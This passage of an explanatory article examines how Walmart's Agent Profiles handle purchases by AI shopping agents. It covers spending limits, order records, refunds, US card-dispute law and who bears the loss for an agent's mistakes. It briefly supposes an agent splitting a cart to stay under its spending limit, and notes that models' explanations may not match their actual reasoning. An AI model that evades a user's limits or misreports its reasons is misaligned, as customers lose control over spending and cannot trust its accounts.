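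A spending limit on each order gives weaker protection against repeated orders because it does not cap the total. A misled agent may also repeat a mistake that a person would make only once. If it chooses an overpriced brand of coffee, it can buy that brand every two weeks, and each order makes the brand look more like the household's usual choice.

The argument also covers only one household. Suppose 200,000 customers ask their agents for a charger and a false listing misleads one agent in ten. If those 20,000 customers each overpay by $16, they lose $320,000 in total. Few would investigate a $16 difference, especially if the charger worked. Walmart could notice that a little-known seller had suddenly become popular with agents, but no individual customer could see that pattern.

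Agents may make such mistakes together because they often have similar preferences. A survey by Latent Space found that all the leading models it tested had the same first choice in 28 of 161 product categories. The shared favorites may simply be the best products, and the survey describes models preferring their own makers' products only for programming tools, not household goods. But a model update can change many customers' purchases at once. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top, and its purchases shifted substantially between products.

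A break-in at an agent's maker could cost far more. With a million linked profiles and a $50 limit on each, one order per customer could come to $50 million. Lower individual limits would reduce that sum, but a cap on the orders Walmart accepts from one agent company in an hour would do more to contain the attack. Walmart's general *Terms and Conditions* for developers let it limit how many transactions a developer sends, although it is unclear whether they apply to the gateway. The cap would have to allow for Black Friday, when a sudden rush of orders is normal.

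## Reviewing orders, removing an agent and recovering money

A customer who receives an unwanted charger has to work out who ordered it, stop further orders and get the money back. Walmart keeps a separate order record for each agent, which makes the first task easier. If two agents and several relatives buy through one account, the customer can open the record for one agent, such as Muse, and see whether it bought the charger.

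Patterns are also easier to see in a separate record. Suppose an agent buys coffee every two weeks, and over three months the price rises from $11 to $16 because the agent has switched brands. That change is much easier to notice in a list of seven orders than among 60 household orders. So are two orders placed a few minutes apart, which may be duplicates or one cart that the agent split to stay under its limit.

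The record can help either side in a dispute. It supports the customer if it shows a $140 order from an agent with a $100 limit, or an order placed the day after the customer removed the agent. But if it shows a $45 order under a $50 limit, it supports a bank that refuses a refund, because the agent had permission to make that purchase.

### What the order record may lack

According to Cross, a complete record of an agent's payment would link the payment to the input that triggered it, the agent's identity, the rule that allowed it and any person who approved it. Walmart knows which agent placed an order and whether the order required approval. It is unclear whether customers can see the approval or the limit that applied on the day of the order.

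The record probably lacks the original request and the agent's reasons, since both stay in Muse. The customer can ask the agent for its reasons afterwards, but the answer is weak evidence because AI models often give plausible explanations that don't match how they reached a decision.

The request itself is better evidence. A message asking for "a 100-watt laptop charger under $35" shows that a 45-watt charger for $45 was the agent's mistake. Customers should save a copy of the conversation as soon as they notice a problem, since it may not stay in the app.

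### A routine for checking orders

A weekly check takes a few minutes. The customer opens each agent's record and looks for orders nobody requested, unusual prices, unfamiliar sellers, wrong addresses and repeat deliveries. They should also look through their own orders, because a browser agent's purchases appear there.

Comparing the records with the card statement once a month can reveal unexplained charges. If the statement shows $412 in Walmart charges, but the customer's own orders total $250 and Muse's total $117, then $45 is unaccounted for. It may be a forgotten store purchase, or someone may be using the card elsewhere at Walmart. Timing can also explain a difference. Under its terms of use, Walmart (2021) charged for most orders only when they shipped, so an order from late November could appear on December's statement. Walmart has since replaced those terms, but many online shops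 charge when orders ship.

### What to do after a bad purchase

If the order has not shipped, the customer should cancel it first, since that option may disappear within hours. They should then turn off the agent's access or switch it to approval mode so that it can't repeat the mistake. If the orders look like a thief's work, the customer should restrict the agent before canceling anything, because the thief could place new orders in the meantime. In that case, the customer should also change the password for the agent's app and sign out its other devices.

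EconoTimes lists two options: revoking the agent's access or deleting its profile. Revoking access is the safer first choice because Walmart has not said whether deleting a profile also deletes the order record. Before deleting a profile, the customer should save the order numbers, times, prices and spending limit, and afterwards note when they deleted it.

A customer can use Walmart's returns process for an item that has already arrived. If the return fails or the order exceeded the agent's permission, the customer should contact Walmart and ask which agent placed the order, what limit applied and whether anyone approved it. For an ordinary mistake, the customer should contact the bank only after trying Walmart, but should contact it immediately about a suspected theft. Federal deadlines for disputing a charge keep running while Walmart considers a complaint.

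Customers need to describe the problem accurately to the bank. If an agent orders the wrong printer cartridge and the customer reports the purchase as fraud, the claim is false, and Walmart can contest it with a record showing that the customer authorized the agent.

### Orders in progress when the customer removes an agent

Accounts of the announcement and the launch do not explain what happens to orders already under way when a customer removes an agent. Orders that Walmart has accepted most likely continue, because they belong to the customer's Walmart account. A customer who wants to stop both the agent and an order would then have to cancel the order separately.

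After a customer removes an agent, any order still waiting for approval should lapse because the agent no longer has permission to buy. But if the agent set up a subscription, such as a monthly coffee delivery, Walmart may treat each delivery as part of an existing arrangement and keep charging for it. Customers should check their account for subscriptions and open orders, and check again a few days later in case Walmart took time to cut off the agent's access token.

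### What Walmart's returns process covers

Radar Digital reports that Walmart's usual return rules apply even when an agent makes an improper purchase. This is convenient for most mistakes, because a customer can return an unwanted charger, for example, without having to prove that the agent misunderstood the request.

But the process works only for goods that Walmart accepts back, which may rule out an opened cold remedy or a gift card that a thief has spent. Under Walmart's 2021 terms, the buyer bore the risk of loss for an electronic gift card as soon as Walmart sent it. If a product did not match its description, the buyer's only remedy was to return it unused, which is difficult with a charger that has to be plugged in to test.

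A refund may also leave out the delivery fee and the driver's tip, and it doesn't cover damage the product causes. ConductAtlas' *Walmart Terms of Use*, an automatically generated summary of the version dated 9 September 2026, reports that Walmart excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses as far as the law allows. If a faulty $45 charger ruined a $900 laptop, Walmart would probably rely on that clause. The buyer might still have a claim against the charger's maker or seller.

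According to the same summary, customers must take disputes to individual arbitration, a private process that replaces court, and give up the right to join a class action. This matters most for losses too small to pursue alone, such as a $16 overpayment caused by a false listing.

Frequent returns could lead Walmart to restrict a customer's account. Its 2021 terms allowed this for anyone who abused the returns policy, and ConductAtlas lists a similar provision in its record of the current terms. Walmart has not said whether it would treat repeated returns differently if they were due to an agent's mistakes rather than the shopper changing their mind.

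### Credit cards: unauthorized use and billing errors

US law in some cases protects credit card holders more than a shop's returns policy does. Section 1026.12(b) of Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person who used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

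Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. It can be implied, as when permission to do the weekly shopping includes choosing the brand of flour. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's own conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe the user has permission.

This definition matters more than the $50. Under the official commentary on Regulation Z, a cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders online using only the card's details. Visa and Mastercard also have zero-liability policies that usually waive the $50. A customer will therefore probably owe nothing if they can show that a purchase was unauthorized, but may owe the full price if they can't.

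Section 1026.13 covers billing errors, including unauthorized charges, charges for goods that the customer did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed, and missing refunds. The customer must send the card issuer a written notice that arrives within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

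The rule on delivery covers a seller's mistake but not an agent's. If the listing said 100 watts and the charger supplies 45, the seller did not deliver what it agreed to. But if the listing correctly said 45 watts and Muse overlooked it, the seller delivered what Muse ordered, so the customer has no billing error on that ground, even if the charger is unsuitable.

Regulation Z also lets cardholders take some complaints about a purchase to the card issuer after trying to resolve them with the seller. For most independent sellers, the purchase must exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, so a $45 charger from one of these sellers would not qualify.

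### Debit cards: when the customer gave someone access

Regulation E, which covers debit cards, defines unauthorized transfers differently. Under section 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without *actual* authority and the consumer receives no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person the "access device" (a card, code or other means of access to the bank account), the person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

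The official commentary applies this strictly. If a customer gives a relative a debit card to buy $50 of groceries and the relative spends $300, the customer is liable for all $300.

It is debatable whether the exception covers Muse. Muse never receives the debit card, and its access token gives it access to a Walmart account rather than a bank account, so the customer arguably has not given it an access device. A bank could reply that permission to charge a stored debit card is another "means of access" to the customer's bank account. The customer's reading fits the text better, but the rule was written with people borrowing cards in mind.

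Even without this uncertainty, a debit card is riskier for an agent's purchases. The money leaves the customer's account before a dispute is settled, and Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include a seller's failure to deliver as agreed. A customer who doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of the statement that shows them also faces unlimited liability for later transfers that a report would have prevented. A household with both cards should generally let the agent use the credit card.

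### Whether software can make a binding purchase

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The act calls these programs electronic agents and defines them as acting "without review or action by an individual". This largely rules out a customer's argument that, because one program ordered the charger from another, nobody agreed to buy it.

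The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and state that the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. This rule is easy to apply to a program that reorders paper when stock runs low, but harder to apply to Muse, which chooses among thousands of products and runs on Meta's computers. The customer uses Muse, but Meta also employs it to provide a service, so a lawyer could dispute whose tool it is.

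Under Section 10 of the Act, someone who types 120 instead of 12 into an automated shop can cancel the effect of the error if the shop offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not benefit from them. Because the rule covers an individual's own error in dealing with another party's program, it doesn't clearly cover a customer who correctly asked for 12 cartons of eggs but whose own agent ordered 120.

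### How well the added-cardholder comparison works

Walmart used the comparison with an added cardholder to explain limits and tracking, not to assign blame. Extending it to blame would be unfavorable to the customer, because account holders are normally responsible for an added cardholder's purchases, even ones they would never have approved.

In a 1978 Alabama case, Robert Martin had lent his American Express card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held Martin responsible for the whole amount because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card, so the $50 limit on liability did not apply.

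The shops that accepted Martin's card did not know about the $500 limit, so they could reasonably believe that his associate had permission to spend more. With Agent Profiles, Walmart stores the agent's limit and has promised to apply it. It would struggle to claim that a $140 order appeared to be authorized when the limit in its own records was $100.

A customer can also ask an added cardholder to repay the money, and can sue if necessary. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so the customer would have to seek repayment from the company that runs it, whose terms may limit such claims.

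The comparison does give account holders another reason to check their records. In a case decided by a federal appeals court in 1996, an employee had obtained a card on her company's account and charged hundreds of thousands of dollars to it. The company received the statements but failed to examine them, and the court held that this failure could create apparent authority for her later charges. A bank could make a similar argument against a customer who ignored an agent's order record for a year.

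### Three disputed orders

The rules lead to different results for an unwanted order within the spending limit, an order above it and an order placed after the customer has removed the agent. The law is fairly settled only for the first, because the other two results come from applying older rules to a new kind of purchase.

| Order | Did the agent have authority? | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|---|
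| $45, under a $50 limit, but unwanted | Almost certainly | Not unauthorized, so the customer normally relies on returns | Same |
| $140, above a $100 limit and never approved | Probably not, because Walmart knew the limit | Strong claim that the charge is unauthorized | Good claim, unless the access-device exception applies |
| Placed two days after removal | No | Strongest claim | Strong claim, especially if the customer also told the bank |

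When an agent orders something the customer doesn't want, the order is still within the customer's permission, because the customer let the agent choose. Even if a customer who asked for a 100-watt charger never authorized a 45-watt one, the agent had at least apparent authority to buy it, because Walmart did not see the request and the customer's own setting told it to accept orders up to $50. The result changes if a thief placed the order through a stolen Muse account, because the customer gave the thief no permission. The shopper in WSOC TV's report on a misused Walmart account had this simpler argument.

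A customer who finds an order above the limit first has to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a limit that excludes delivery or two orders that each stayed below it. If Walmart accepted a single $140 order without approval, it failed to apply the customer's instruction. A bank might still argue that the agent is the customer's tool, so the customer made the purchase and no one else used the card. In that case, the customer would have a separate argument against Walmart for ignoring the limit it had agreed to apply. Keeping the goods would weaken the unauthorized-use claim in the table, because that claim requires that the customer receive no benefit.

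Once the customer removes an agent in the Walmart account, its permission ends and Walmart knows it. Removal doesn't make earlier orders unauthorized, even if they ship afterward. With a debit card, telling Walmart may not be enough, because the access-device exception, if it applies, ends only when the customer notifies the bank. A short message to the bank on the day of removal is a sensible precaution. The customer can also ask the bank to stop a repeating debit payment, normally by giving at least three business days' notice.

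### Who should pay for an agent's mistake

Reports conflict over who currently bears these losses. Cross writes that card network rules written for human buyers make merchants liable for disputed agent purchases by default. Huxiu, citing the personal-finance publication Kiplinger, reports that banks may treat a wrong purchase as authorized by the customer. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, calls this a new refund trap.

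The two accounts probably describe different outcomes of the same process. If a bank accepts that an online card purchase was fraudulent, the card network's rules usually let it take the money back from the merchant, but the fraud claim fails and the customer pays if the bank decides the customer authorized the purchase. A dispute over an agent's mistake is therefore mainly about whether the bank classifies the purchase as fraudulent or authorized.

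Some merchants use their terms to place the risk of using AI agents on customers. Target, a rival US retailer, changed its terms on 22 March 2026, before it introduced a shopping assistant based on Google's Gemini. Under the new terms, quoted by TechSpot, the assistant's purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". This applies even when the assistant makes a mistake, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). Futurism reports that a Target spokesperson told Business Insider customers can still try to return such purchases. Under a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, customers of the grocery service Instacart connect outside automated systems "at your own risk".

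A shop's terms cannot remove the protection that federal law gives a cardholder against the bank. But a customer who has agreed that every purchase by an agent is authorized will find it harder to convince the bank that a purchase was unauthorized. Walmart's promise to accept ordinary returns is more useful to customers than Instacart's warning, though it places no duty on Meta or any other agent maker.

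Card networks have a commercial reason to resolve the question. At an Axios event, Mastercard's Sherri Haymond predicted that AI agents would help start many future transactions, according to Huxiu. Neha Narkhede, co-founder of the risk-management company Oscilar, replied that authorization would hold the business back until the industry decides who can let an AI pay and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The networks' agent tokens and Google's signed mandates could provide evidence in a dispute, but someone still has to decide who pays when an agent follows the mandate and buys a poor product.

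Banks have so far focused on keeping agents out of customers' accounts. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks a double-digit number of unauthorized login attempts by agents each week, according to Cross. Blocking logins reduces the risk of large transfers but doesn't help with a $45 purchase on a card stored at Walmart.

The National Consumer Law Center supported a 2024 bill in Congress that would have extended Regulation E to payments that a fraudster tricked the consumer into making. A customer whose agent buys from a false listing is in a similar position, since the customer gave permission but someone obtained the payment by deception. Consumer Reports has worked with Stanford researchers on "loyal agents", which would have to put their users' interests first. Under such a duty, a customer could complain to the agent's maker when the agent favored a worse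 product.

US proposals in 2026 deal mainly with harms other than mistaken purchases. Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. As Cross describes it, the bill would extend computer-crime liability to developers and operators whose agents cause hacking damage, so it would not cover an agent that buys the wrong item. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that AI developers should not be exempt from liability for what their systems do, but his statement created no new right to a refund.

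There is a good argument for making agent companies pay for clear mistakes. Only Meta can both compare the request with the order and improve Muse. If Meta had to refund a customer who asked for a 100-watt charger and got a 45-watt one, it would have more reason to check the wattage. But many requests are vague, and a customer who asked for "a good charger" could blame the agent after changing their mind. Companies would also pass the cost of refunds on to users. A narrower rule could avoid many of these problems by making the company pay only when the saved conversation shows that the order contradicted an explicit instruction.
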